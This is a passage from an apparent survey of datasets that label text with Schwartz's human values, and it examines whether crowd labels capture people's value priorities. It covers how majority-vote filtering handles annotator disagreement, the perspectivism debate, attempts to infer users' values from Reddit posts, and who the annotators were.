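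A newer dataset also starts from machine labels but asks people to label the texts afresh. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, wanted to test whether language models can recognise Schwartz's ten values in Russian. They built their test set as follows:

1. They pooled 70,649 short Russian texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics and messages that an earlier project had classed as inappropriate.
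2. ValueLlama, a language model specialised in values, chose a value for each text.
3. GPT-4.1-mini, a general model from OpenAI, labelled 43,165 of them again and could also answer "none".
4. The two models chose the same value for 14,516 texts, about a third. From these, the team kept the 100 with the highest scores for each value, or 1,000 in all.
5. Twelve annotators, who had a guide to the ten values beside them, chose the most prominent value in each text. Every text received two such labels.

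At least one of the two annotators chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. The first figure is generous because a match with either annotator counted. The annotators agreed on 62.4% of the texts, which gives a kappa of 0.58. That is only moderately better than ValueNet's 0.48, although the team had picked texts on which two models already agreed. Agreement was limited partly because annotators had to choose a single value from ten. A text about obeying a safety rule might express conformity or security, and two people who see both may still rank them differently.

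Chetvergov and colleagues state that the label records the value a situation expresses, not whether the situation is morally acceptable. The distinction is unusually clear in their texts because 306 of the 1,000 come from the messages classed as inappropriate. A crude boast about controlling other people is a good example of power, and an annotator can label it that way without endorsing it.

### What each dataset asks

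The following table puts these datasets next to ValueNet.

| Dataset | Size | Question | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 entries | Does this event promote or hinder the value? | +1, -1 or 0 for one of 10 values | Situations from Social Chemistry 101; four crowdworkers each |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 104,000 situations, 292,000 rules | Which rule of conduct applies, and how many people would agree with it? | A written rule, its judgement from "very bad" to "very good", and an estimated share of people | Reddit, everyday stories and Dear Abby; crowdworkers |
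| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments | Which values does the argument draw on? | Any of 54 values in 20 categories | Six sources, mostly arguments written to order; three crowdworkers each |
| Human Value Detection 2024 | About 3,000 texts | Which values does each sentence refer to, and does it attain or constrain them? | Two columns for each of 19 values | News articles and manifestos; annotators with research experience |
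| ValuePrism | 31,000 situations, 218,000 items | Which values, rights and duties bear on the action? | A written item that supports, opposes or could do either | Queries to Delphi; GPT-4, with crowdworkers checking a tenth |
| The Russian set | 1,000 texts | Which value does the text express most clearly? | One of 10 values | Messages and ethics examples; two models and 12 annotators |

Annotators for five of the six datasets are asked, in some form, which values a text involves. Those for Social Chemistry 101 are instead asked about norms and other people's opinions. None of the annotators are asked whether they themselves approve of the act or how much a value matters to them. The Russian annotators do pick one value over nine others, but they pick the one most prominent in the text, so a pacifist and a soldier should both choose power for the boast.

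The first premise therefore holds in a weak sense. The labels record how people apply words like "security" to events, which a developer can use, but they do not record people's values in Schwartz's sense. That would require knowing which values each person puts first.

### Same labels, opposite verdicts

A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose that a person's view of an event *s* is a weighted sum over the ten values:

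U(s) = Σₖ wₖ Vₖ(s)

Here Vₖ(s) is how far the event serves or harms value *k*, and wₖ is how much that value matters to the person. If U is positive, the person favours the act. ValueNet provides estimates of Vₖ but no data for estimating wₖ.

The labels here for the earlier example, "reporting my brother to the police", are invented. Security gets +1 because the report makes other people safer, conformity gets +1 because it complies with the law, and benevolence gets -1 because it harms someone close. Ana and Ben accept these labels but have different priorities, which are scaled so that each person's ten weights add up to 1.

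| Value | Label | Ana's weight | Ana's total | Ben's weight | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +1 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Conformity | +1 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Benevolence | -1 | 0.10 | -0.10 | 0.30 | -0.30 |
| The other seven | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | **+0.25** | 1.00 | **-0.15** |

Ana would report her brother and Ben would not, but as annotators they would have given identical answers about which values were involved. Hiring a thousand more annotators would make those labels more certain, but it would not help anyone decide whether to report a brother.

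Mirzakhmedova and colleagues open their dataset paper by noting that people can share values and still rank them differently, and give privacy and a safe country as an example. Sorensen and colleagues, who also built a dataset, write that two people may make opposite decisions because they value the same things to different extents.

Labels are sometimes enough to judge an action without knowing how much weight a person gives each value. If the labels for all the relevant values are positive, or all are negative, their weighted sum has the same sign for everyone who gives those values positive weight. Returning a lost wallet may be such a case. But developers need guidance least in such cases, and they would need the labels for all ten values to be sure that none conflicts with the others. ValueNet has labels for only a few values per text, which isn't enough to rule out a conflict, although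 its model can estimate the missing labels.

The labels also don't record how strongly an action affects a value. Reporting a brother who stole a bicycle and reporting a brother who is planning to poison a reservoir both get +1 for security. Ben might well report the second. With his weights, he would do so once the effect on security exceeded 2.5 on the same scale, since 0.10 × 2.5 + 0.05 − 0.30 = 0, but the labels stop at +1.

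Finer scales help with this up to a point. Kim and colleagues score texts from -10 to +10, but they fit the scores separately for each value, so a 6 for security need not be as large an effect as a 6 for benevolence. The formula still adds the two scores as if they were on the same scale.

The formula can be criticised as too crude. Some people would never hand over a sibling, whatever the gain in security, and a weighted sum cannot describe them unless it gives benevolence an enormous weight. Sorensen and colleagues separate duties from values partly because duties do not give way easily to competing concerns. A person's weights might also differ between work and home, and Liscio and colleagues make a similar point when they ask for a separate list of values in each context. These criticisms are fair, but the labels are still not enough, because each criticism adds something about the person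 that a developer would have to find out.

Combining ValueNet with Social Chemistry 101 would not recover the weights a person gives to different values. A statistician could estimate those weights from one person's verdicts on many situations with known labels. ValueNet labels situations from Social Chemistry 101, which also contains judgements, but those judgements are about the actions in its rules. For the situation "wanting to call the cops on my neighbors", one rule says that people should report crimes, and its judgement concerns reporting crimes in general. The judgements also come from many workers, who were stating norms for a child, so the resulting weights would describe a mixture of conventions and not any person's priorities.

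### Where the weights could come from

A developer can accept all of this and reply that the labels were only meant to supply V, and that surveys or the users themselves can supply w. This is a good reply, and several groups have built parts of such a system.

Questionnaires such as Schwartz's portraits measure value priorities most directly, because they were designed to. For other surveys, researchers first have to connect the questions to values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) does this for the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. It uses several language models to label each question with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it touches, and keeps the labels that win a majority vote. It then converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, according to how strongly the answer endorses those values, and combines the numbers into ten scores per respondent,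 one for each value.

This produces weights for a great many people with little effort. But it also brings back the practice Schwartz described as hazardous, inferring general priorities from opinions about particular matters. The link between an opinion and a value depends on the models' vote. If the vote assigns a question about obedient children to conformity when many respondents have religion in mind, every respondent's conformity score will be inaccurate, and a larger survey will not correct it.

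Users can also set the weights themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model scores how strongly a post supports each of Schwartz's values, from 1 (slightly) to 6 (strongly), so that people can re-rank their own feeds by value. As in the formula, the model estimates which values are in the post and the user decides how much each one matters, so nobody has to infer the user's priorities. This suits a feed because each person sees only their own ranking. It helps less when one decision affects people with different weights, as it would for Ana and Ben's family.

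Some kinds of personalisation do not supply weights. Epstein and colleagues built a system that uses a few of a user's own ratings to learn which values that user sees in posts. Its predictions correlated with a person's ratings 66% better than other people's ratings did, and 28% better than the consensus did. In one post, "Not every disability is visible!", all the annotators saw a strong concern for equality but disagreed on whether it also expressed humility. The system can learn that a user tends to see humility in such posts. This gives the user a personal version of V but does not show whether humility matters to that user.

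The most ambitious version of the reply is to infer priorities from what people write. Kim and colleagues use a person's or group's texts to compute a profile that gives each value a strength, then use the profile to steer a language model's answers. They tested this on OpinionQA, a set of opinion-poll questions with answers from different groups of Americans. In one of the better results, the profiles raised the model Phi-4's accuracy in predicting religious groups' answers from 44.5% to 57.4%. This suggests that the profiles carry information about what people think, though a profile can also improve predictions merely by revealing which group a person belongs to.

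Errors in recognising values also carry over into such profiles, and they do not cancel out. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 20 language models on their 1,000 Russian texts. The models chose the expected value 68.3% of the time and had it among their top three choices 89.2% of the time. Their mistakes were mostly in one direction. They read 29.5% of the texts about universalism as benevolence, often taking a demand for fairness to everyone as a story about kindness to someone, but read only 2.9% of the texts about benevolence as universalism.

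Across all the texts combined, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. The models' errors would tend to make a user who writes mainly about equal rights look like someone who cares most about friends and family, and a longer posting history would only increase the system's confidence in that profile. The size and direction of the errors also differed between models, so switching models could change a user's profile.

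### Reddit posts and questionnaires

Two of the studies that trained models on ValueNet also used them to infer values from Reddit posts, and both compared the results with surveys. Van der Meer and colleagues collected 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 users. They used their model to label each comment with the relevant values from the set of ten. For each user, they then divided the number of mentions of each value by the total number of value mentions, so someone with 60 mentions of security among 200 value mentions would get 0.30 for security. They state their assumption that how often people mention a value indicates how much they prefer it.

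That assumption is doubtful. Their model ignores whether a post supports or opposes a value, so a user who attacked religious customs every day would score higher for tradition. Borenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole forums. The forums with the most talk of tradition included one for religion, one for asking priests questions and one for atheists. A forum for combat footage ranked near the top for security. People write about a value because they hold it, but also because they resent it, because something threatens it or because a forum exists to discuss it.

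Subject matter also affected van der Meer and colleagues' profiles. Security was the most frequent value among users from a Brexit forum, and self-direction among users from a forum on Black Lives Matter. Still, the profiles contained some signal, because values that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as achievement and power, tended to go together.

The team then tested whether people who disagree with each other have less similar profiles. They ran 100 tests, varying the forum, the similarity measure and the minimum number of value mentions. For each they computed a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Most tests favoured the view that profiles made no difference. Six had a Bayes factor above 3, the usual threshold for some evidence in favour, and five of those came from the forum on Black Lives Matter.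 A few results of this size are not surprising in 100 tests.

To see whether poor profiles were to blame, van der Meer and colleagues recruited 26 people online, who filled in the 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire and said whether they agreed with 22 Reddit posts. This gave 572 judgements. The researchers then compared the participants' questionnaire profiles with the estimated profiles of the people who wrote the posts. Most of the results were inconclusive instead of negative, which they take as a sign that estimated profiles need careful checking against self-reports. Their experiment could not provide that check because the participants had not written the posts, so no one in the study had both kinds of profile.

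Borenstein and colleagues studied 11,616 communities instead of individuals. Their second model predicts whether a community is for or against a value, which corrects the most obvious fault in counting mentions, but the results are sometimes hard to believe. For example, contributors to a monarchist forum were found to talk about tradition a great deal and to oppose it. Perhaps they complain about the state of their traditions and the model classifies the complaints as opposition.

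In the first of two comparisons with surveys, they measured how much people talked about tradition in the forums of the 50 American states and compared this with polls by the Pew Research Center. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.55 with conservative ideology and 0.63 with religiosity, so tradition tended to come up more in the forums of more conservative and more religious states. The polls did not measure Schwartz's values, and the test covered only one of the ten, but the result is evidence that posts reflect something about the people of a place.

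The second comparison was closer to what a developer would need. Schwartz and Cieciuch's questionnaires give scores on the ten values for 49 cultural groups, and Borenstein and colleagues had enough Reddit posts for 32 of the countries. They translated the posts into English, scored them and compared how the two methods ranked the countries on each value. The average correlation was -0.03, so a country's rank on Reddit was no help in predicting its rank on the questionnaire.

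Weak classifiers explain at most part of this. When three annotators ranked Reddit posts by how closely they related to a value, their rankings correlated at 0.63 with each other, and the model's ranking correlated at 0.51 with their average. A model that good should have picked up some of the differences between countries if the posts had contained them. Borenstein and colleagues point instead to differences between Reddit users and survey respondents, and to online discussion being more reactive than answering a questionnaire. Machine translation may also have obscured differences between countries. They conclude that nobody should use online behaviour as a direct proxy for survey results without further investigation.

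A better test would take posts and questionnaires from the same people. For example, for *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (2020), researchers recruited 125 undergraduates who shared their Facebook data and completed Schwartz's original survey, and then centred the scores. They had to collect the data themselves because social media datasets with such personal value scores are generally not available. Van der Meer and colleagues hope for similar resources but expect them to be very hard to gather outside the laboratory. They also say that any application must let users influence how a system builds their profile, which would at least let someone who often criticises tradition correct a mistaken profile.

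## Disagreement between annotators: mistake or difference of view

Suppose four workers read "I looked through my daughter's diary because I was worried about her" and judge whether the action promotes security. Carla answers "yes", because a parent who knows more can protect a child better. Dev answers "no", because security also covers stable relationships and snooping damages them. Emma can't tell whether there was anything to worry about, so she picks "unrelated". Farid means to click "yes" but clicks "no" by mistake.

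ValueNet would drop this sentence because no three answers match. The second premise is that dataset makers can remove such differences without losing anything that matters. This is true of Farid's slip but not of the difference between Carla and Dev, at least for anyone who wants to know whether reading a child's diary serves security. In Emma's case, it depends on whether more context would settle the matter.

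In the data, Farid's "no" looks the same as Dev's, but Harvey and colleagues point out that each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. A team can retrain or remove careless annotators, rewrite unclear instructions, and add context to a text that contains too little. None of this would make Carla and Dev agree. Only instructions that specified which view of security to take could do that, and the labels would then record the view of whoever wrote the instructions.

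Mistaking disagreement for error can also be unfair to workers. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low-agreement answers as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Disagreement on that scale more likely meant the task was unclear.

### Annotation as measurement

Harvey and colleagues argue that labelling is a form of measurement and that teams should check it as social scientists check their own measurements. In ValueNet, the concept being measured is a value as Schwartz defines it, the instrument is the question workers answered, and the main check is how far the workers agreed. But agreement between annotators is evidence of only one kind of reliability, where reliability means that repeating a measurement gives the same result.

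Teams can raise agreement between annotators by recording less detail. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team could not agree on how to label interrupted exchanges sentence by sentence, so it labelled longer passages instead. A stereotype that a lawyer repeated three times then counted only once, although repetition probably affects a jury.

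Test-retest reliability, which is measured by having the same person label the same text again after some time, is more useful for telling mistakes from differences of view. Mistakes should vary between occasions, while settled views should mostly stay the same. Few papers report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. The check is also imperfect, because someone like Emma may waver between two readings without being careless, and researchers have no agreed rule for how long to wait.

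The few results available suggest that people are often inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. As a rough baseline, two people who share the same view and are both that inconsistent will also differ from each other about 25% of the time.

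ValueNet's workers differed from each other 35.1% of the time. If they were as inconsistent as the annotators in those four tasks, inconsistency alone would account for about 25 of the 35 percentage points. The other ten would need a different explanation, such as stable differences of view. The tasks differ, so this is only a guide to the possible size of the effect, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in ValueNet could be noise, which its makers had good reason to remove.

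### Letting annotators withdraw a label

Annotators can also help identify their own mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI*, on a task about logic instead of values. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first statement makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. They could choose more than one label and explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

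In one pair of statements, the first gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second puts the price at up to $5. Two annotators answered that the first statement leaves the second open, because it mentions only how low the price may go. A third answered "true", but all four later rejected that answer. The fourth answered "false" and later withdrew it, although two of the others still found the reasoning acceptable.

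Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their explanation. By this standard, 37.6% of the pairs contained at least one error. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so many of the differences remained after the annotators had reconsidered. The error rate is probably higher than usual, because the team chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

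Agreement rose further, to 0.69, when the team instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. This increase is weaker evidence that the removed explanations were mistakes, because a majority vote would raise agreement even if it removed only unpopular readings.

The same procedure could work for value labels. Farid would presumably withdraw his "no" when he saw it again. Carla and Dev would probably keep their answers, and each might also find the other's explanation reasonable.

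*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) statistically divides variation in labels into the difficulty of each item, the stable tendencies of each annotator, and the tendency of particular pairs of annotators to agree or differ. In its case study, item difficulty alone did not explain the disagreement. Individual annotators had stable tendencies, and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. These patterns are evidence against carelessness, since random clicking would not produce them. They do not prove that annotators held considered views, because a shared misunderstanding of the instructions could also produce them.

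### What the three-of-four rule does

How well ValueNet's three-of-four rule works depends on why workers differ. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible workers would answer "yes" and the rest, *q* = 1 − *p*, would answer "no". If the four workers are a random draw, the chance that the scenario survives is

S = (p⁴ + 4p³q) + (q⁴ + 4q³p)

The first bracket is the chance that three or four workers say "yes", and the second is the chance that three or four say "no". With an even split, each bracket is 5/16, so S is 10/16, or 62.5%.

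| Split among possible workers | Scenarios that survive | Survivors labelled with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 95.1% | 0.4% |
| 80/20 | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| 70/30 | 73.5% | 11.4% |
| 60/40 | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| 50/50 | 62.5% | No minority; chance sets the label |
| Even three-way split | 33.3% | No minority; chance sets the label |

The rule works very well if the differences are mistakes. If everyone would answer "yes" on reflection but clicked "no" 15% of the time, they would contradict themselves on about a quarter of repeated questions, much like the annotators in the research that Xu and Jurgens cite. The rule would keep about 90% of the scenarios, and only 1.3% of those would have the wrong label.

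If the differences are real, the rule does much worse. It removes little more than a third of the scenarios on which people are evenly divided. The rest stay in the dataset with a label that depends on which four workers happened to see them. A fifth of those that remain look unanimous, because four workers agree by chance on 12.5% of all evenly divided scenarios. Filtering alone raises agreement between pairs of workers on these scenarios from 50% to 60%. When people are split 60/40, more than a quarter of the remaining labels give the minority view.

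More workers would reduce the errors. With 20 workers and the same three-quarters threshold, only about 4% of evenly divided scenarios would stay in the dataset. For scenarios that split people 60/40, the figure would be 13%, and hardly any of those would be labelled with the minority's answer. But a model trained on the dataset would then have very few examples of questions that divide people. With four workers, the rule removes some contested scenarios and keeps others with labels that make them look settled.

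The rule also ignores how far apart the answers are. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" that separates opposed camps from mere spread. It uses the shares of annotators who choose the low end, the middle and the high end of a scale:

Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The index is 1 when half the annotators are at each end and 0 when no annotators oppose each other. One joke about Donald Trump and fake news scores 1 because three annotators rated it inoffensive and three rated it offensive.

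ValueNet's answers can be treated as such a scale, with "unrelated" in the middle, though the fit is loose. Two "yes" and two "unrelated" answers then score 0, because nobody thinks the event harms the value. Three "yes" answers and one "no" score 0.5. ValueNet dropped the first scenario and kept the second, although only the second has opposing answers. The single "no" might be a mistake, and Zhang and Çöltekin warn that estimates based on a few annotators are unreliable.

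Contested texts are hardest to detect automatically when annotators are most divided, which is when detection matters most. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict from the text how polarised ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language would be. When the true polarisation index was close to 1, the models typically predicted about 0.4. Examples this polarised were rare in the data, and the models had no information about the annotators' politics or experience.

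### How people read values in posts and arguments

The most detailed evidence on disagreement about Schwartz's values comes from Epstein and colleagues. They asked 281 Americans to install a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds on X, formerly Twitter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, removed posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable to show. It also gave the rest a preliminary score for each value, so the team could include enough posts about rare values.

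In the main study, 1,079 people in the United States each rated 30 posts on 19 values, which gave 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. The scale ran from 0 (the post does not reflect the value) to 6 (it reflects it strongly). Participants began with four practice posts and had to correct any wrong answer before moving on. They then took a test on four posts whose values were clear in a pilot study, and needed at least two right answers to continue. The test was lenient, but it should have excluded people who had not understood the task at all.

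To save time, participants first marked which broad groups of values were present in a post, then saw the specific values only in those groups. This may have turned one disagreement about a group into several about its values, since someone who found no concern for others in a post gave 0 to every value in that group.

For each post, Epstein and colleagues compared how two sources ranked the 19 values, using Spearman's rank correlation.

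| A person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure is very conservative and that only the comparisons between rows are meaningful. Most of the ratings are 0, so a small change can move a value past many others in the ranking. If two people each see one faint value in a post and choose different ones, their correlation is about -0.05, although they agree that the other 17 are absent. The measure also leaves out posts in which both people see no values, because a correlation cannot be calculated when they agree in this way. A correlation of 0.201 therefore does not mean that people hardly agree about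 values.

The comparisons do show that a shared reading exists. People agreed more with the group average than with another individual, which would not happen if everyone's reading were purely personal. The model trained on agreed cases did better still, roughly matching the average of eight or more people. Averaging removes some noise, as the second premise assumes.

Other results suggest that it also removes real differences. For eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, personal security, societal security and the two kinds of self-direction. A tendency to give high ratings to everything probably doesn't explain this, because it should link people's own values to their ratings of posts for nearly all 19 values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project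 their own values onto what they read. If so, a post's label for achievement depends partly on how many of its raters value achievement strongly.

Some participants explained their answers. One post was about an American football player who publicly thanked their fourth-grade teacher. One participant thought it was about thanking those who inspire us, which Epstein and colleagues interpret as dependability and caring. Another thought it was about the player's success. Neither had misread the post, since it contained both themes.

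Disagreement also varied by value. On the scale from 0 to 6, a person's rating differed from the others' average by 1.62 points for caring and for humility, but by only 0.41 for personal security. People mostly agreed that personal security was absent, with an average rating well below 1 even in posts the team had picked for that value, so the smaller difference does not mean that they share a clearer idea of it.

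The adjusted model tests whether a person's differences are stable enough to predict, which purely random differences would not be. After rating the posts, everyone answered the same 25 questions about how far a given post reflected a given value. Epstein and colleagues had chosen these questions in a pilot study with 51 people because they best captured how raters differed. For each value, they then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict a person's rating from their 25 answers and the trained GPT-4o's scores.

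The improvement, from 0.294 to 0.334, is modest, and part of it may come from extra data, since the random forests learned from 3,000 posts and the trained GPT-4o from 600. Participants also answered the 25 questions in the same session as the main task, which lasted about an hour. The result is evidence that their readings were consistent within that hour, but they might have answered differently a month later.

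People also disagree about the values behind arguments. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used the individual annotators' answers behind the Touché23-ValueEval dataset. One argument favours a multi-party political system because it would bring in new ideas. One annotator linked this argument to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest possible reasons for these answers: more parties might give people equal opportunities, or they might solve problems better and so make citizens safer.

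For eight common values, the team tried to predict which arguments would divide four annotators. A language model trained directly to predict disagreement reached an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The text therefore helps to explain where people differ, which would be surprising if most differences were mistakes. However, models that first predicted each annotator's labels and then compared them did worse than guessing, with an F1 of 0.36 at best, so it was easier to predict that an argument would divide people than who would take which side.

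### Perspectivism and its critics

Results like these are the main evidence for perspectivism. Its supporters want dataset makers to publish each annotator's answers and to test models against those answers instead of a single correct label. They argue that majority votes erase minority views and that many texts have more than one reasonable reading.

They also object to an assumption in older statistical methods. As Xu and Jurgens explain, these methods assume that each text has one hidden correct label and estimate each annotator's reliability from their answers. Someone who consistently departs from the common view then looks incompetent. If Dev often saw damage to relationships where others saw protection, such a method would give his answers less weight, however carefully he chose them. Newer methods predict each annotator's answers separately, without this assumption.

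The linguist Mathieu Valette argues in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024) that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. An annotator may honestly report an impression of a text and still be wrong about the text. The study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues supports this point, since its annotators presumably meant the labels they later withdrew. This point counts against treating every answer as equally good, but a perspectivist need not do that. Weber-Genzel and colleagues consider removing errors compatible with keeping reasonable variation.

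Valette also notes that annotators may be tired, hungry or worried when they answer, and that most of them do repetitive, badly paid work. These conditions can cause variation in their answers, so a researcher who treats all variation as a range of perspectives may mistake the effects of exhaustion for differences of view. Valette would prefer fewer, more thoughtful judgements of longer texts. This criticism applies to datasets like ValueNet, whose workers judged isolated sentences in batches of ten.

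Another objection is that some stable differences between annotators are prejudices. Xu and Jurgens report research linking annotators' racial and political attitudes to how toxic they found texts, including texts in African American English. A model that accurately predicts a prejudiced annotator's answers will reproduce the prejudice. Xu and Jurgens find that fairness tests in this field mostly describe how models treat different annotators and rarely address how models should treat them. Keeping every answer preserves the annotators' views, but someone still has to decide which of them a system should act on.

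These objections are good reasons to check individual answers before using them. They do not justify the second premise, because a majority vote does not check answers either. It removes Dev's considered "no" as readily as Farid's slip, and it keeps any prejudice that most annotators share.

### Grouping annotators and predicting dissenters

A separate model for each annotator needs a lot of data and computing power, so Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tried groups instead. They worked with 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Their method has four steps:

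1. Measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the texts that both have labelled.
2. Put annotators who tend to agree into the same group.
3. Combine the answers within each group into one label per text.
4. Train models to predict each group's label, and let the groups' predictions vote on the final answer.

The method needs no information about who the annotators are, and it also helps when some of them have labelled few texts. In a set of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, one of the 11 annotators had labelled 46% of the texts and another only 4%, too few to train a good model. Separate models for all 11 reached an average F1 of 0.24 when they voted together, while models for three groups reached 0.51. Grouping was useful in the 15 datasets that had more annotators than labels per text, and in 11 of these, voting by groups beat voting by individuals.

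The results are of limited help in preserving minority views. Belay and colleagues scored the final predictions against the majority's labels, so even perfectly capturing a minority view did not improve a model's score. They also set the number of groups by the number of labels per text, usually three, whether or not the annotators' views formed three groups. Within each group, a majority vote could still discard a dissenter's label.

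In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 English datasets, including two drawn from Social Chemistry 101. For each annotator, they calculated how often others gave the same text a different rating, then compared this figure with the size of the algorithms' errors for that person.

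The algorithms predicted a person's ratings less accurately the more that person disagreed with others. For each standard deviation increase in disagreement, the average squared error rose by 0.025, with the full range of ratings scaled to 1. On ratings from 0 to 100, a typical error of 30 points would grow to about 34. The ratings of people who had labelled fewer texts were not significantly harder to predict, which surprised Lowmanstone and colleagues.

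Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that algorithms that predict individual annotators' labels tend to favour people with popular opinions. That would be a serious problem for perspectivism, because majority voting already removes unpopular views. However, careless annotators also disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict random clicks. Lowmanstone and colleagues assumed that the makers of the datasets had collected sincere answers. If the hard-to-predict annotators had labelled some texts twice, researchers could see whether they were inconsistent or had steady views that the algorithms failed to learn.

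Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is sensible when annotators differ because the task is unclear, but for value labels it could defeat the purpose of recording annotators' own views. If the guidelines told Carla and Dev whether reading a diary serves security, a model would predict both of them better only because they had stopped giving their own answers.

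## Whose judgements the datasets contain

Even a dataset that kept both Carla's and Dev's answers would contain only the answers of people its makers had recruited. The third premise is that these people can represent the people whose judgements ought to count. To test it, we need to know who the annotators were, whether other people would have answered differently, and whose judgements ought to count.

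### The people behind a ValueNet label

Reddit users, story writers and the headline writers of an advice column influenced ValueNet's labels without ever seeing the labelling task, because they decided which situations to describe and how to describe them. One Dear Abby headline in the collection that ValueNet draws on reads "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home". Its wording favours the host, and an annotator has no way to learn the guests' side.

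Forbes and colleagues then used keywords to remove the worst of the hateful confessions, and chose sentences from the stories that were likely to mention two people. Qiu and colleagues searched the remaining material for their own value keywords. Two PhD students decided the answers to the hidden check questions.

Qiu and colleagues describe the workers who gave the labels as experienced but publish nothing about their age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics or country.

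Forbes and colleagues report that, of the 137 workers behind Social Chemistry 101, 89% were white and 7% Black, 55% were women, 63% had no children, and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Qiu and colleagues hired ValueNet's workers separately, so these figures do not describe them.

Both teams limit their claims to "English-speaking cultures represented within North America". Forbes and colleagues can support that description with data on how long their workers had lived in the United States, but Qiu and colleagues give no figures to support it. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found most Mechanical Turk workers are from the United States or India. Qiu and colleagues do not mention restricting the task by country, so some of ValueNet's labels may come from people in India.

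### What 100 workers thought other people believe

The missing information would matter little if people of all backgrounds gave the same answers. Forbes and colleagues tested this by having 50 workers analyse each of 400 rules of thumb, such as "It's good to work at home". They used regression to estimate how the answers varied with the workers' backgrounds.

Women, city dwellers, people in larger households and people in states that vote Democratic tended to guess that more people would agree with a judgement. Gender had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.104 per standard deviation. Since gender had two values here, the gap between women and men is about twice that, or about a fifth of one step on the five-step scale if the ratings were in their original units.

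The political effect is hard to interpret because Forbes and colleagues used the voting record of each worker's state, so a Republican in California would count as living in a Democratic state. Background had even less influence on how good or bad workers rated an action. Only education had a significant effect in the published table, although Forbes and colleagues also mention gender and age in the text. But workers were supposed to transcribe the judgement expressed in the rule, which left them little room to differ.

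The effects are also less certain than they look. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, obtained the workers' demographics from the dataset's lead author and report that only 100 people gave all the answers. Fifty workers judged each of the 400 rules, so each person gave about 200 answers on average. Forbes and colleagues say they controlled for the rule or action, but do not mention controlling for the individual worker. Without that control, a few men who habitually gave low estimates could create what looks like a reliable difference between the sexes.

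Galarnyk and colleagues measured how much the workers agreed on what share of people would accept each rule. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was -0.032, slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

Alpha could be close to 0 even if the workers did not answer at random. If most of them thought that most rules were widely accepted, their answers would often match, but chance agreement would also be high. Even so, one worker's estimate was a poor guide to another's for the same rule, and most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have an estimate from only one worker. Galarnyk and colleagues also cite evidence that people often overestimate how widely others share their opinions. If so, a different pool of workers would give a different picture of what "most people" think.

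In August 2024, the team then put the same question to 11 language models and compared each model's answers with the most common answer in each group of workers. Nine models gave answers closest to those of people aged 18 to 29, and the other two were closest to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, but three were closest to people earning less than $30,000, so the link with higher income is weaker than the link with youth.

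Both links depend on few people. The $75,000 group had 15 members, and only seven or eight of them would have rated any given rule. Galarnyk and colleagues report no test of whether chance could explain which group came closest. They did not compare ethnic groups, which would have been difficult because 83 of the 100 workers were white.

### Volunteers in other countries

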